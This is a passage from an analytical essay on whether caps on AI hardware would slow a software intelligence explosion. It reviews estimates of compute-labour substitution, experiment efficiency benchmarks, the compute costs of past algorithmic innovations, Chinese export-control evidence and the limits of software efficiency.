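The first estimate isn't very robust either. Whitfill and Wu describe their checks as giving qualitatively similar results, but when they calculate compute prices another way, σ falls from 2.58 to 0.89, which is below 1 and makes the inputs mild complements. A year later, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), which Whitfill and Wu co-wrote, called the findings inconclusive.

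Cunningham and colleagues would like companies to give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute and compare the results. Since this would be expensive, they suggest cheaper versions, such as varying AI labour instead of human labour, or asking managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

Fixed hardware can stop an explosion even in the middle case of σ = 1, which has no ceiling. Only the labour input grows, so r is multiplied by labour's weight. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* gives compute a weight of about two thirds. Its growth rates for software, labour and compute give an r just below 1, which fixed hardware reduces to about a third of that value. Greenblatt's exponents and growth rates give an r of 1.5, which falls to 0.9 on fixed hardware. That is close enough to the threshold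 of 1 that a small change in the inputs would reverse the conclusion. He put the odds that a software-only explosion is feasible at about 50%.

### Whether experiments have to grow with the models

Whitfill and Wu's two estimates rest on different assumptions about whether useful experiments must grow with frontier models. The dispute about compute depends more on that question than on the exact value of ρ.

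If experiments of a fixed capability are good enough, doubling software efficiency doubles both the number of experiments a company can run and the number of researchers. Research effort then doubles too, so ρ drops out of the calculation and the condition for an explosion is again that r is above 1. *Modeling a constant compute automated AI R&D process* makes the similar point that the production function describes a single period and leaves out how accumulated algorithmic gains make the same compute more productive later.

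Now suppose that an experiment is informative only if it uses, say, 1% as much compute as the next frontier training run. Better algorithms make the experiment and the frontier run more powerful by the same factor, so the company can run no more experiments than before with the same compute. Whitfill and Wu find that if σ is below 1 in this case, an explosion requires new improvements to get easier to find as software advances. If improvements did get easier to find, human researchers could set off an explosion without any AI help, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

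Forethought's note argues that the second case implies algorithmic progress should already have slowed. Training runs have grown much faster than the world's stock of AI compute, so the number of near-frontier experiments the world can run has fallen over the past decade, yet algorithmic progress doesn't seem to have slowed. One commenter replied that an individual company spending 100 times as much per model as before can also spend 100 times as much on experiments, and so can still run just as many at a thousandth of the full scale. Davidson was not confident about what had happened inside companies.

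Some discoveries may need large models. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that much of the measured gain in efficiency may come from a few innovations whose benefit grows with training compute. A commenter on *Slow corporations* doubted that anyone could have developed tool use or reasoning models by experimenting with systems the size of GPT-2, because those models weren't capable enough for the experiments to produce any signal.

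Developers could also get round the problem with smaller training runs. The reply to that commenter was that automated researchers could aim for a run of about 10²⁵ FLOP and do many experiments close to that size. This would give up about three orders of magnitude of training compute, equivalent, by the reply's estimate, to a little over four years of algorithmic progress. If research went 20 times as fast at the smaller scale, developers would recover the loss within a few months, so a hardware cap would change what kind of model they build without delaying them for long.

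AI researchers disagree about how serious a constraint compute is. In the interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), compute came up as a limiting factor in 11 conversations and data in 5. Some interviewees considered the compute limit an engineering problem, while others thought it could rule out explosive growth.

### Limits to working in parallel

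A million researchers could fail to speed up progress even with plenty of compute. *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026) argues that standard growth models overlook this. Unlike a second factory, which doubles output, a second research team adds nothing if it discovers the same algorithm as the first. Extra researchers help only if someone can divide the work into different useful tasks and combine the results.

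Trammell, head of economics at Epoch AI, gives two reasons why AI research can't be split up indefinitely. First, experiments have serial depth: some computations must wait for earlier ones to finish. More chips allow more experiments at once, but shortening each one requires better technology, such as faster chips. Second, researchers have to share what they learn and avoid repeating one another's work. This should be easier for AI systems than for people, because copies can start with identical knowledge and exchange complete logs, but Trammell expects one large improvement in teamwork, not an unlimited one.

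The outcome depends on how fast coordination tools improve. If they keep pace with the growing number of researchers, the usual models still hold. If they improve more slowly but still faster than the technology itself, an explosion still happens, but later. If they improve just fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making it keep rising. Nobody has measured which case applies. Trammell suggests giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same research problem for a fixed period and checking at what group size the extra agents start duplicating work.

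This makes an explosion less likely or slower, but it doesn't make compute caps more effective. If a company already has more AI researchers than it can coordinate, taking away some of the chips they run on would do little to slow its research. The time that experiments and coordination take would limit progress with or without a cap. A cap would add to the delay mainly where a single experiment needs many chips and takes longer on fewer.

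### How well AI chooses experiments

More recent evidence suggests that compute is less of a constraint. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how efficiently AI models use experiment compute. Each model designed experiments and interpreted the results, while the same AI agent, Claude Opus 4.8, wrote and ran the code. The eight research tasks included choosing training data and fine-tuning models. Each attempt was limited to a single H100, 40 hours of chip time and 120 hours overall.

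Twenty-four human experts, at least two per task, worked with the same coding agent under the same limits. The best human attempt on each task became the baseline. If the baseline took 40 chip-hours to reach a score and a model reached it in 20, the model's compute multiplier was 2. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. GPT-4, from 2023, scored 0.03. Among leading models, the multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that.

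In the production function, this kind of skill multiplies K. If the result carried over to frontier research, it would be equivalent to giving the company 2.3 times the experiment compute, and a ceiling of 32 would rise to about 74. A ceiling that rises with every new model is much less of an obstacle than a fixed one, and the company's effective supply of experiments could keep growing even if a regulator froze its stock of chips.

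The benchmark also includes a small direct test of whether thinking can replace experiments. Jaffe and Sherburn had Claude Opus 5.0 keep reasoning while its experiments ran, instead of pausing. It used experiment compute 1.38 times as efficiently, at a 53% higher total cost. The confidence interval for the efficiency ratio runs from 0.86 to 2.18, so there may have been no gain, but efficiency rose with the amount of reasoning across all four settings.

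There are several reasons not to apply the 2.3 directly to a large AI company. The experiments ran one at a time, so the figure means reaching the same score in less than half the time on the same chip. It doesn't mean that half the chips would have been enough. The tasks also had a clear score that took minutes to compute. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method on four tasks, the multipliers of two models fell by about half, though with so few tasks the drop wasn't statistically significant. Since everything ran on one chip, the benchmark also doesn't show whether discoveries at the frontier need frontier-sized experiments.

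The models have also become quicker at reaching good results, but the quality of their final results has not accelerated similarly. Their final scores relative to the experts have doubled about every 14.6 months throughout the period. None of the 540 model submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained a newly invented component, but neither did any of the human submissions, so perhaps the tasks didn't call for invention.

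Jaffe and Sherburn added their trend in research taste to the model by Cunningham and colleagues, who had left research taste for later work. In that model, AI progress can sustain its own acceleration if each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index raises AI R&D productivity by about 15%. Cunningham and colleagues estimate from reported productivity gains that the actual figure is about 9%. On TasteVal, each extra point has recently also raised the efficiency of experiments by about 15%. If AI directed all the experiments and no research money went to people, adding this effect would make AI progress sustain its own acceleration for most of the parameter values that Cunningham and colleagues consider. If a third of the research budget still went to human researchers, the acceleration would not sustain itself whenever experiments took more than about 30% of spending.

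## What past algorithmic advances cost in compute

The compute used for earlier discoveries also helps show how much algorithmic research needs. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) examines the compute used for 36 innovations and concludes that compute caps alone probably wouldn't slow algorithmic progress dramatically. Peter Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, and would have preferred caps to be more effective.

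### The 36 innovations

The innovations come from two open models, Llama 3, made by Meta, and DeepSeek-V3, made by the Chinese company DeepSeek. Both were among the best open models when they came out, and their developers described the training in detail. Barnett listed techniques used in these models or their direct predecessors, and included only those used in pretraining, the long first phase in which a model learns to predict text. For each technique, Barnett estimated the total operations needed to train all the models in the original paper, including those trained only for comparison, and recorded the peak speed of the hardware where possible.

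| Innovation | What it does | Year | Operations (FLOP) | Hardware, in H100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | The network design behind nearly all current language models | 2017 | 4 × 10¹⁹ | 0.08 |
| PTD-P | Splits one model over many chips | 2021 | negligible | 480 |
| FlashAttention | Runs a central step of the Transformer faster | 2022 | 6 × 10²⁰ | 2.5 |
| Chinchilla scaling laws | Balance model size against training data | 2022 | 10²³ | unknown |
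| Multi-head latent attention | Saves memory when the model runs | 2024 | 1.6 × 10²³ | unknown |

Nine of the 36 advances needed a negligible number of operations. Eight of these do exactly the same mathematics faster or spread it over more chips, so nobody has to train a whole model to check that they work. They may still need a lot of hardware for a short time, as PTD-P did. A limit on total operations wouldn't affect this kind of research, but a limit on hardware could stop it.

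The published experiments behind all 36 innovations used about 1.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP in total, a twentieth of the compute for a GPT-4o-sized training run. In theory, the chips that Epoch AI estimates OpenAI had at the end of 2025 could repeat all of these experiments in about 50 minutes. If failed attempts and follow-up work made the true total a hundred times higher, repeating everything would take a little over three days.

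### The two simulated caps

Barnett then simulated two compute caps and found that each would have ruled out only about half of the listed innovations. One cap limits total operations to what OpenAI used to train GPT-2, its 2019 language model, which was somewhat more than 10²¹ FLOP. The other limits hardware to eight H100s.

A cap of exactly 10²¹ FLOP would have allowed 18 of the innovations, but nine of those needed almost no operations. Of the 27 that needed substantial computation, only a third fit under the cap. All eight innovations from 2024 exceeded it, and they would also have exceeded a cap at GPT-2's actual level. Researchers under this cap would have noticed little at first, but by 2024 they would have had to redesign every one of that year's studies on the list.

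The hardware result is based on less data. Barnett has hardware figures for only 23 of the 36 innovations and for none of the eight from 2024. Most of those eight used around 10²³ FLOP, so they presumably ran on many chips.

On the other hand, researchers under a hardware cap can run their experiments for longer. Eight H100s running all year at 30% of their peak speed perform about 7.6 × 10²² operations. That is enough operations for any one of 28 of the 36 innovations, although some of them can't be tested without hundreds of chips at once. Barnett accepts that the simulation overstates the effect of caps in this respect.

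But in the simulation, each innovation also gets the whole compute allowance. A company with thousands of automated researchers would have to divide its allowance among them. On eight H100s, most of the 2024 innovations would each take more than a year. A cap that allows any single project can still prevent the thousands of parallel projects that a software intelligence explosion would probably involve.

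### Whether research is becoming more expensive

For the innovations that needed more than negligible operations, operations grew by a factor of about 2.5 a year, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.9 to 3.4. The hardware used across the list grew by a factor of about 2.1 a year. Performance per dollar improved by a factor of only about 1.3 a year, so cheaper chips explain only part of the growth. If the trends continue, the median innovation in 2028 will take about 10²⁴ FLOP and hardware equivalent to 1,000 H100s. Barnett suggests that caps near those levels might then slow algorithmic progress, though they would still be a tenth to a hundredth of the compute in companies' frontier training runs in 2025.

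At that point, a company limited to 1,000 H100s would need all of them for about 39 days to run the experiments for one median innovation. That would seriously constrain a company with a million AI researchers.

The projection is quite uncertain. Over four years, the upper end of the confidence interval for operations is eleven times the lower end. The projection is also based on how many operations researchers used, which may be well above what they needed. People with bigger clusters tend to run bigger experiments, and in Barnett's data operations rise with the available hardware. A cap might therefore eliminate some of this growth without slowing progress much.

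### What the dataset leaves out

Estimates based on published papers omit some of the compute behind past advances, which makes caps look weaker than they would be. Papers mostly report experiments that worked, so the estimates leave out failed trials and early exploration. They also leave out the earlier research each technique built on and the later work that checked whether it still helped in large models, which can take much more compute than the original study. Unpublished innovations at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic are missing too. These probably needed more compute than the published ones because the companies work at the largest scale, but outsiders can't check.

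The abundance of compute has the opposite effect, because the leading researchers of the period had little reason to conserve it. Under a cap, they would have used less, much as Davidson expects automated researchers to, and perhaps looked for different innovations that suit small systems.

Barnett also leaves out post-training, which is everything developers do to a model after pretraining. Post-training used to take much less compute than pretraining, so its experiments presumably needed less compute too, and leaving them out made caps look more effective. Developers have been putting more compute into reinforcement learning, so this may no longer be true.

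These corrections don't exactly offset each other, and the number of failed trials per success could be very large. Still, Barnett seems right that a leading company with half its chips would have enough compute to discover techniques like these for the first time.

A more serious problem is that the simulation gives every innovation equal weight, so a small change to how a model tracks word order counts as much as the Transformer. If a few innovations produced most of the progress, it matters much more whether a cap would have stopped those few than how many it would have stopped in total.

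### Changes that pay off in large runs

Researchers, including several from Epoch AI, estimated that better algorithms made language model training about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find the sources of this gain. They took a small modern Transformer, undid its improvements one at a time and measured how much more compute it then needed to reach the same score. Most of the improvements reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. All of them together, including the switch to the Transformer from the older LSTM design, which reads text one word at a time, reduced it by a factor of 7.9, whereas multiplying the separate gains would have given 21.7. Even with published estimates for the improvements they hadn't tested, the total stayed below 100.

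They then trained LSTMs and Transformers at a range of sizes and found that the Transformer's advantage grew from 7.9-fold at a low level of performance to 29-fold at a higher one. Extrapolating to 2017 compute levels gives an advantage of about 77-fold. They call such a change scale-dependent, meaning that its benefit grows with training compute.

One extrapolation to 2023 levels of compute gives an efficiency gain of 352 times for the switch from LSTMs to an early Transformer and 3.7 times for the Chinchilla scaling laws. The other advances it includes contribute a further factor of 2.6, for a total of about 3,360. The Transformer and Chinchilla gains, which both depend on scale, make up 88% of the total in logarithmic terms.

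Measured efficiency can rise without any new invention. If a company trains the same Transformer with more compute every year, the Transformer's efficiency advantage over the LSTM grows, and this counts as algorithmic progress in the usual statistics. According to Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, which uses figures from the first version of the paper, efficiency rose 21,400-fold between 2017 and 2025 with the historical growth in compute, but would have risen only 155-fold if training runs had stayed at 10¹⁸ FLOP.

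Gundlach and colleagues based these numbers on LSTMs trained with less than 10¹⁷ FLOP and extrapolated to runs 100,000 times larger, which Epoch AI considers heroic. Researchers have also spent years learning how to scale Transformers and very little time on LSTMs, so better tuning might narrow the gap. But Gundlach and colleagues probably understated how much gains depend on scale, because they treated mixture-of-experts, a design that uses only part of the network for each word, as a constant twofold gain. Forethought cites two studies in which this gain grows with compute, one estimating it at 7-fold at 10²² FLOP and the other at 20-fold at 10²⁰.

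Both of the big changes are on Barnett's list. Developing the Transformer took a single machine whose eight chips were together less than a tenth as fast as one H100, so it would have stayed well under either cap. The Chinchilla study used about 10²³ FLOP and would have exceeded the operations cap. Discovering a scale-dependent innovation can evidently take little compute, but its later benefits require large training runs. A cap on those runs could therefore slow progress even if it didn't slow the discovery of new ideas.

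### How a small experiment can miss one

Suppose AI researchers have two ideas. One is a tweak that makes training 1.3 times as efficient at any scale. The other is a new network design whose efficiency gain doubles with every tenfold increase in compute.

| Compute per test (FLOP) | Gain from the tweak | Gain from the new design |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁷ | 1.3 | 0.4 |
| 10¹⁸ | 1.3 | 0.8 |
| 10²⁰ | 1.3 | 3.2 |
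| 10²² | 1.3 | 12.8 |
| 10²⁵ | 1.3 | 102 |

At 10¹⁸ FLOP, the new design has a gain of 0.8, meaning it needs 25% more compute to match the old one. Researchers who test only at that size will keep the tweak and drop the design, losing a hundredfold gain in a frontier run. With 10²⁴ FLOP, they can run either a million tests at 10¹⁸ FLOP or 100 tests at 10²² FLOP, where the new design is clearly better, and adding more AI researchers doesn't change this choice.

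Careful researchers would test at several sizes, notice that the gain keeps doubling, and extrapolate. Tests at 10¹⁶, 10¹⁷ and 10¹⁸ FLOP together use only 11% more compute than the largest alone. Davidson's case for small experiments relies on this kind of extrapolation, which works when the trend is smooth and large enough to stand out from the noise.

The Chinchilla case shows how extrapolating from small training runs can go wrong. In 2020, OpenAI researchers published a rule for dividing compute between model size and training data. Later work traced its errors partly to the small models they had tested. According to Forethought, the old rule and the Chinchilla rule perform about equally well at 10²⁰ FLOP, but the old one wastes around 90% of the compute at frontier scale. Researchers limited to small runs might never have noticed the mistake, though it would also have wasted very little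 of their compute.

Small tests sometimes show no trend to extrapolate. Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, the method behind reasoning models, rewards a model for its successes, so a model that never succeeds learns nothing. Forethought thinks this method probably depends on scale but finds no conclusive evidence. Small tests can also overstate how well an idea will work at large scale. Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who helped pretrain GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations look good at small scale and then disappoint at large scale. Under a strict cap, automated researchers could have many promising ideas but too little compute for the large tests needed to tell which ones work.

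It is less clear how strict the cap would have to be. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) describes tests of several techniques on a scaled-down version of GPT-2. Three that help at any scale gave a combined 3.5-fold gain, so some progress is possible with very little compute. Josephson also points out that leading companies' "small" experiments now run on dozens or hundreds of H100s, which is probably enough to reveal many scale-dependent gains. A cap that halved a company's chips would leave plenty for such tests.

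The scale needed to make these discoveries may also fall over time. If reasoning training requires a capable model rather than a particular number of operations, better software will make it possible with smaller training runs. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, a reasoning model released in 2025, took about as much training compute as GPT-3 did in 2020 but does substantially better on a standard knowledge test. A fixed cap on operations would then prevent fewer discoveries each year.

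Forethought adds that scale-dependence doesn't clearly make a software intelligence explosion less likely. Past progress on fixed compute was slower than people had thought, which suggests slower progress under a cap. But larger training runs may make possible innovations that nobody has yet had the compute to look for. If so, a freeze after several more years of building data centres would leave AI researchers more to find than a freeze now.

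### Better data

Some of the gains attributed to better algorithms come from better training data. Beren Millidge argued this in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), while noting signs that algorithms had begun to contribute more. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, tested the idea by combining model designs from 2019 to 2025 with public datasets from the same years and training the combinations with up to 10¹⁹ FLOP. At that scale, the newer data made training 12 times as efficient, and the newer designs 3.7 times. The two gains were largely independent.

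Improvements in data could make caps less effective. Patel and Han cite Ryan Greenblatt's observation that automated researchers could find many such improvements by trial and error, training models on different data and comparing the results. If small models are good enough for these comparisons, a company could make a lot of progress on data with few chips. Epoch AI also notes that AI capabilities improved during a recent year in which training compute hardly grew, which is easier to explain by better data than by scale-dependent algorithms.

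However, filtering out bad text may matter less for large models, which can learn from almost any text. Forethought cites a study in which the benefit of filtering shrinks as compute grows, until it's best not to filter at all. So small-scale results could mislead researchers about data, just as they can about algorithms. Patel and Han's runs were tiny by frontier standards, and most of their datasets were selected from the same collection of web pages, which limits how much better one could be than another. They didn't test synthetic data, which is text written by AI models for training.

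Synthetic data can also hide how much compute an advance required. Distillation trains a smaller "student" model on the outputs of a larger "teacher", and the compute counted for the student usually excludes the teacher's. In an early example that Epoch AI cites, the student kept 97% of the teacher's capabilities with 3% of the original training compute, but the teacher had to be trained first.

### The Chinese comparison

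China is the closest case to a natural experiment with a compute cap, because US export controls restrict its access to advanced chips. *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates from satellite images that one of China's largest AI data centres has the equivalent of about 81,000 H100s, with a 90% interval of 36,000 to 141,000. This is about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) expects Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, to produce about 1/25 as much total compute as Nvidia.

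The gap between the models is much smaller. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* puts the best Chinese models several months or more behind the American frontier, and Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, says the lag may be as long as nine months. A country that stays a constant number of months behind is progressing as fast as the leader. At first sight, then, a very large shortage of compute seems to leave a country less than a year behind without slowing its progress at all. Barnett similarly expects export controls to have little effect on algorithmic progress in rival countries.

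But Chinese developers can learn from models that companies outside China trained with far more compute. In November 2026, Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents for *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs bite*, carried by AsiaOne, and found that they describe widespread distillation from American models. In one case, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, turned them into 10,750 training examples in two languages and used them to further train an Alibaba model. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason the gap has narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers disagreed, calling it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

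Nobody has measured how large the lag would be without distillation. Under a worldwide cap, there would be no unrestricted leader to learn from, so the Chinese lag probably understates how much such a cap would slow progress. Differences in spending also complicate the comparison, because Chinese companies would probably have less compute even without export controls. Brookings notes that Alibaba plans to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years, whereas Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone.

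Distillation can't be the whole explanation, because Chinese companies have also made their own discoveries. DeepSeek developed five of the 17 innovations that Barnett lists for DeepSeek-V3. Four of the five took roughly 10²³ FLOP each, which is less than a week on 1,000 H100s. A company with Chinese levels of compute can easily do research on this scale, but it is far above the GPT-2 cap that Barnett simulated. The export controls have never been strict enough to test a cap like that.

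## How far software could improve on the same hardware

If a cap stops hardware from growing, AI can keep improving until its software is about as good as those chips allow. There must be such a limit, since no program could give a pocket calculator the abilities of a top scientist. Nobody knows how to derive the limit from theory, so existing estimates are based on the human brain and a guess at how much better a machine could be.

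### The comparison with human learning

Davidson and Houlden compare the compute a human brain uses by adulthood with the compute needed to train an AI. They assume that the brain does the equivalent of 10¹⁵ operations per second, about the peak speed of one H100. Thirty years is roughly 10⁹ seconds, so growing up and learning a profession takes about 10²⁴ FLOP. They suppose that the first AI able to automate all AI research will take 10²⁸ FLOP to train, a tenth of what Epoch AI thinks the largest company could manage by the end of the decade. Training would therefore have to become 10,000 times more efficient to match human learning.

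The ratio is meaningful only if the AI and the human end up about equally capable. GPT-4o's training took only 10 to 50 times as much compute as a human upbringing, but GPT-4o couldn't do a researcher's job. Davidson and Houlden therefore assume that an operation in the trained AI is as useful for research as an operation in an expert's brain. This roughly fits their definition of full automation, in which each researcher is replaced by 30 AI systems that think 30 times as fast as a human. A company with 1,000 researchers and enough computing power for 10²¹ operations per second could run a million brain-equivalents, or 1,000 per researcher, close to the 900 the definition requires.

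Both compute figures are very uncertain, so the estimated gap ranges from two to six orders of magnitude. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), a rough research note, estimates five orders of magnitude, based on a projection, made well before GPT-6 existed, that its training run would use 10²⁹ FLOP. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) also estimates that language models are very roughly 100,000 times less efficient than people.

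Under this method, the more compute the first automated researchers need, the more room there is for later improvement. If better algorithms made full automation possible with 10²⁶ FLOP, the gap to human learning would be two orders of magnitude instead of four.

The comparison also leaves out the hundreds of millions of years of evolution that shaped how the brain learns. The brain is good evidence that very efficient learning is possible, but not that anyone could find an equally efficient algorithm quickly.

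### Beating the brain

Human learning is presumably not the best possible. Davidson and Houlden list seven ways a machine could do better and guess a range for each.

| Possible improvement | Assumed gain in efficiency |
|---|---|
| Much more training data than a person meets in a lifetime | 10 to 100,000 times |
| Spending all the learning time on relevant material | 3 to 10 times |
| Better material to learn from | 3 to 300 times |
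| Escaping the brain's physical constraints | 3 to 100 times |
| Combining and extending the best of human genetic variation | 3 to 10 times |
| A fundamentally better learning algorithm | 3 to 30 times |
| Sharing knowledge directly instead of through language | 3 to 10 times |

The brain's physical constraints include slow signals and connections that adjust only to what happens near them. In an artificial network, one calculation can adjust every connection at once. But AI hardware also has constraints, such as the time needed to fetch data from memory, and the brain has the advantage that its hardware and software evolved together.

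Multiplying all the low figures gives a gain of about 7,000, and multiplying all the high ones gives about 10¹⁴, or roughly four to 14 orders of magnitude. Davidson and Houlden consider the top of this range extremely high and suspect they have counted some gains twice, so they lower it to ten. Adding the two to six orders of magnitude needed to match human learning gives a total of six to 16. The Forethought note adds the same four to ten to its own estimate of five and uses the midpoint of the result, about 12. Its allowance of four to ten for surpassing the brain comes from Davidson and Houlden, so its agreement with their total isn't independent support.

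Most of these figures are guesses, as Davidson and Houlden acknowledge. They call the distance to the limit a massive uncertainty, yet their model treats every value from six to 16 orders of magnitude as equally likely and assigns no probability to anything lower. Past gains offer little support for that minimum. The largest they cite is a hundredfold improvement over three years in training models as good as GPT-2. Even the estimated 22,000-fold gain between 2012 and 2023, much of which seems to depend on larger training runs, is only a little over four orders of magnitude.

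The range also describes how much more capable AI could become with the same training compute. The compute needed to reach a fixed level of ability probably can't fall nearly as far. Davidson and Houlden point out that nobody could train a human-level AI with the compute GPT-4 uses for a single pass through its network.

That lower limit matters for caps meant to prevent dangerous training runs. *The Closing Window* (2026) warns that controlling AI through compute would probably become infeasible if one consumer graphics chip could train a catastrophically dangerous model. If such a model needs at least the abilities of a human expert, training it on a single H100 would take about a century with software as efficient as human learning. Training it within a year would require software about 100 times as efficient.

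### The scaling-law estimate

The largest item in the table, the gain from more data, relies on the Chinchilla scaling laws. These imply that a developer should train a language model on about 20 tokens (short pieces of text) per parameter (an adjustable number in the network). A brain has perhaps 10¹⁴ synapses, which are analogous to parameters. If it takes in one piece of data per second, it has seen only about 10⁹ by the age of 30. Under the Chinchilla rule it would need 2 × 10¹⁵, which would take more than 60 million years at that speed.

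By this standard, the brain is a very large network trained on very little data. A much smaller network trained on much more data should perform equally well with far less compute. Davidson and Houlden cite a calculation by Tamay Besiroglu that this would reduce compute by 4.5 orders of magnitude, near the top of the range in the table.

James Tillman, a research fellow at Forethought, doubts this estimate. According to the summary of Forethought's podcast *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026), with Tillman and Davidson, the estimate implies an ideal brain the size of a honeybee's that learns for a million years. A honeybee has fewer than a million neurons, while a human has about 85 billion. Such a small brain seems unlikely to be able to hold what a human expert knows, however long it studied.

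The scaling laws come from experiments on language models, and the calculation extrapolates them to a network with 100,000 parameters for every data point. Davidson and Houlden accept that the brain may follow completely different laws. They still think it very plausible that brains are undertrained, because animals don't live for thousands of years.

Removing this item altogether would lower the bottom of the overall range by one order of magnitude and the top by five, leaving five to 11 orders of magnitude after the same deduction for double counting. Tillman's objection therefore mainly weakens the highest estimates. The case for at least a few orders of magnitude depends more on the gap between AI training and human learning.

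### How many years of progress this is

Effective compute has recently grown about tenfold a year, so Davidson and Houlden equate six to 16 orders of magnitude with six to 16 years of AI progress. About six years passed between GPT-2 and o3, an OpenAI reasoning model.

That rate includes hardware growth, which a cap would stop. Davidson and Houlden attribute about half of recent progress to software, so software alone would need 12 to 32 years at its recent pace. If training efficiency triples every year, it would need about 13 to 34 years. But *The Closing Window* cites estimates of up to 60-fold a year, which would cut this to between three and nine years. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, finds that published estimates of efficiency progress differ by an order of magnitude, more than estimates of any other input to the paper's model.

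All these conversions use the pace set mainly by human researchers, and automated researchers could cover the same distance much faster. Their progress would probably start to slow long before they reached the limit. Davidson and Houlden assume that r, the returns to research, falls steadily to zero at the limit. From their median starting value of 1.2, r drops below 1 about a sixth of the way to the limit, and progress on fixed hardware then starts to slow. They warn that the real decline could come much earlier or much later.

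### Whether data would run out first

AI developers have relied on rapidly growing amounts of training data, and a common objection is that the data will run out long before software reaches its limit. Davidson, in an essay for Forethought, replies that the amount of data shouldn't matter much, because more efficient software achieves the same result with less compute and data, and researchers can use the same dataset in many experiments.

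He takes data quality more seriously. Developers have improved it by filtering web text and by paying experts for good examples. OpenAI reportedly paid more than 100 former investment bankers around $150 an hour to build financial models for training. Once AI is better than the experts, they can no longer supply better examples. AI systems would have to make their own, by thinking for longer or by setting problems whose answers are easier to check than to find.

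Another difficulty is that AI researchers might match humans on techniques they had read about but fall behind on ones they had invented themselves. Today's models understand the Transformer because they have read millions of posts, tutorials and programs about it. If AI researchers invented a successor, no such material would exist. A few AI-written papers would hardly be enough, because current models learn from 100,000 to a million times as many tokens as a person processes in a lifetime.

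Davidson argues that data problems would slow each step without stopping the acceleration. Suppose AI would otherwise take four months to go from human level to somewhat above it, and one more month to reach superintelligence. If data problems made every step 50% longer, those steps would take six months and one and a half months. He would be surprised if data problems made the whole explosion take more than twice as long.

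In Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, former GovAI researcher Tom Reed expects much longer delays. AI research requires skills such as running enormous computing clusters and coordinating dozens of projects, and much of the necessary knowledge is in people's heads or depends on studies nobody has done. Reed thinks even an ambitious effort to record it would need months of data to start, would fail at first, and could stretch the takeoff by several years. Peter McIntyre, whose company builds training environments for AI developers, says there are too few top experts to design them and that rushing would "just produce slop".

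Davidson's reply works only if the handicap stays about the same from one step to the next. One commenter on his essay suggested that AI may need roughly human learning efficiency just to keep its research judgement up to date, in which case the acceleration might not start until AI reached that level. But AI companies do AI research themselves and can watch where their systems fail, so they are better placed to collect data on AI research than on most other jobs.

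The two sides disagree much more about how long progress would take than about how far it could go. But a compute cap would worsen the shortage of data. If AI systems have to think at length to produce good training examples, producing them uses inference compute, so a company with fewer chips could make fewer of them.

### Stopping short of the theoretical limit

Ord points out that an intelligence explosion could level off at several heights. The highest is the limit of intelligence itself, since even a perfect reasoner would have to run experiments to learn about the world and might be unable to predict chaotic systems. Chips and neural networks may impose lower limits. The best possible silicon chip may fall far short of what physics allows, and the best possible neural network may be far worse than the best software for the same chips. Training data may also lack whole kinds of knowledge,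 especially things people can't put into words. Progress may stall even earlier because of some weakness in the AI that started the explosion.

If hardware is frozen, the limit of the algorithm type is probably the most important. The range of six to 16 orders of magnitude rests on the assumption that AI researchers could move on from neural networks if those turned out to be the obstacle. Suppose the true limit is 11 orders of magnitude away but neural networks can deliver only three. Software would improve a thousandfold and then stop improving until someone discovered a different way of learning. Reed suspects that automated researchers would be especially bad at finding new paradigms. Davidson expects companies to have huge numbers of AI researchers search for them in parallel.

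A cap might make scale-dependent algorithms harder to find if, as Gundlach and colleagues suggest, discovering them takes a lot of compute. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* cautiously projects that a further 10,000-fold increase in training compute would come with a roughly thousandfold gain in efficiency, because the two have grown together in the past. If the extra compute causes that gain, a hardware freeze would prevent most of it.

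Ord also notes that even unlimited effective compute might not make current systems good at tasks whose answers nobody can reliably score. AI could therefore reach the limit of efficiency and still be worse than people at some things. This is only partly reassuring, since many programming and hacking tasks can be scored clearly.

### How a cap changes the limit

A company's effective compute can never exceed its hardware multiplied by the best possible software efficiency. Halving its chips therefore halves that limit, and removing 90% of them cuts it by a factor of ten. If the best algorithms need large training runs, the limit falls further.

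A lasting freeze on total operations would also rule out gains from better chips and from more chips. Forethought estimates these gains at about six orders of magnitude from better chips and five from more chips, assuming that the energy comes from Earth. With the 12 from software, an unrestricted intelligence explosion could raise effective compute by about 23 orders of magnitude, of which the freeze would remove about 11.

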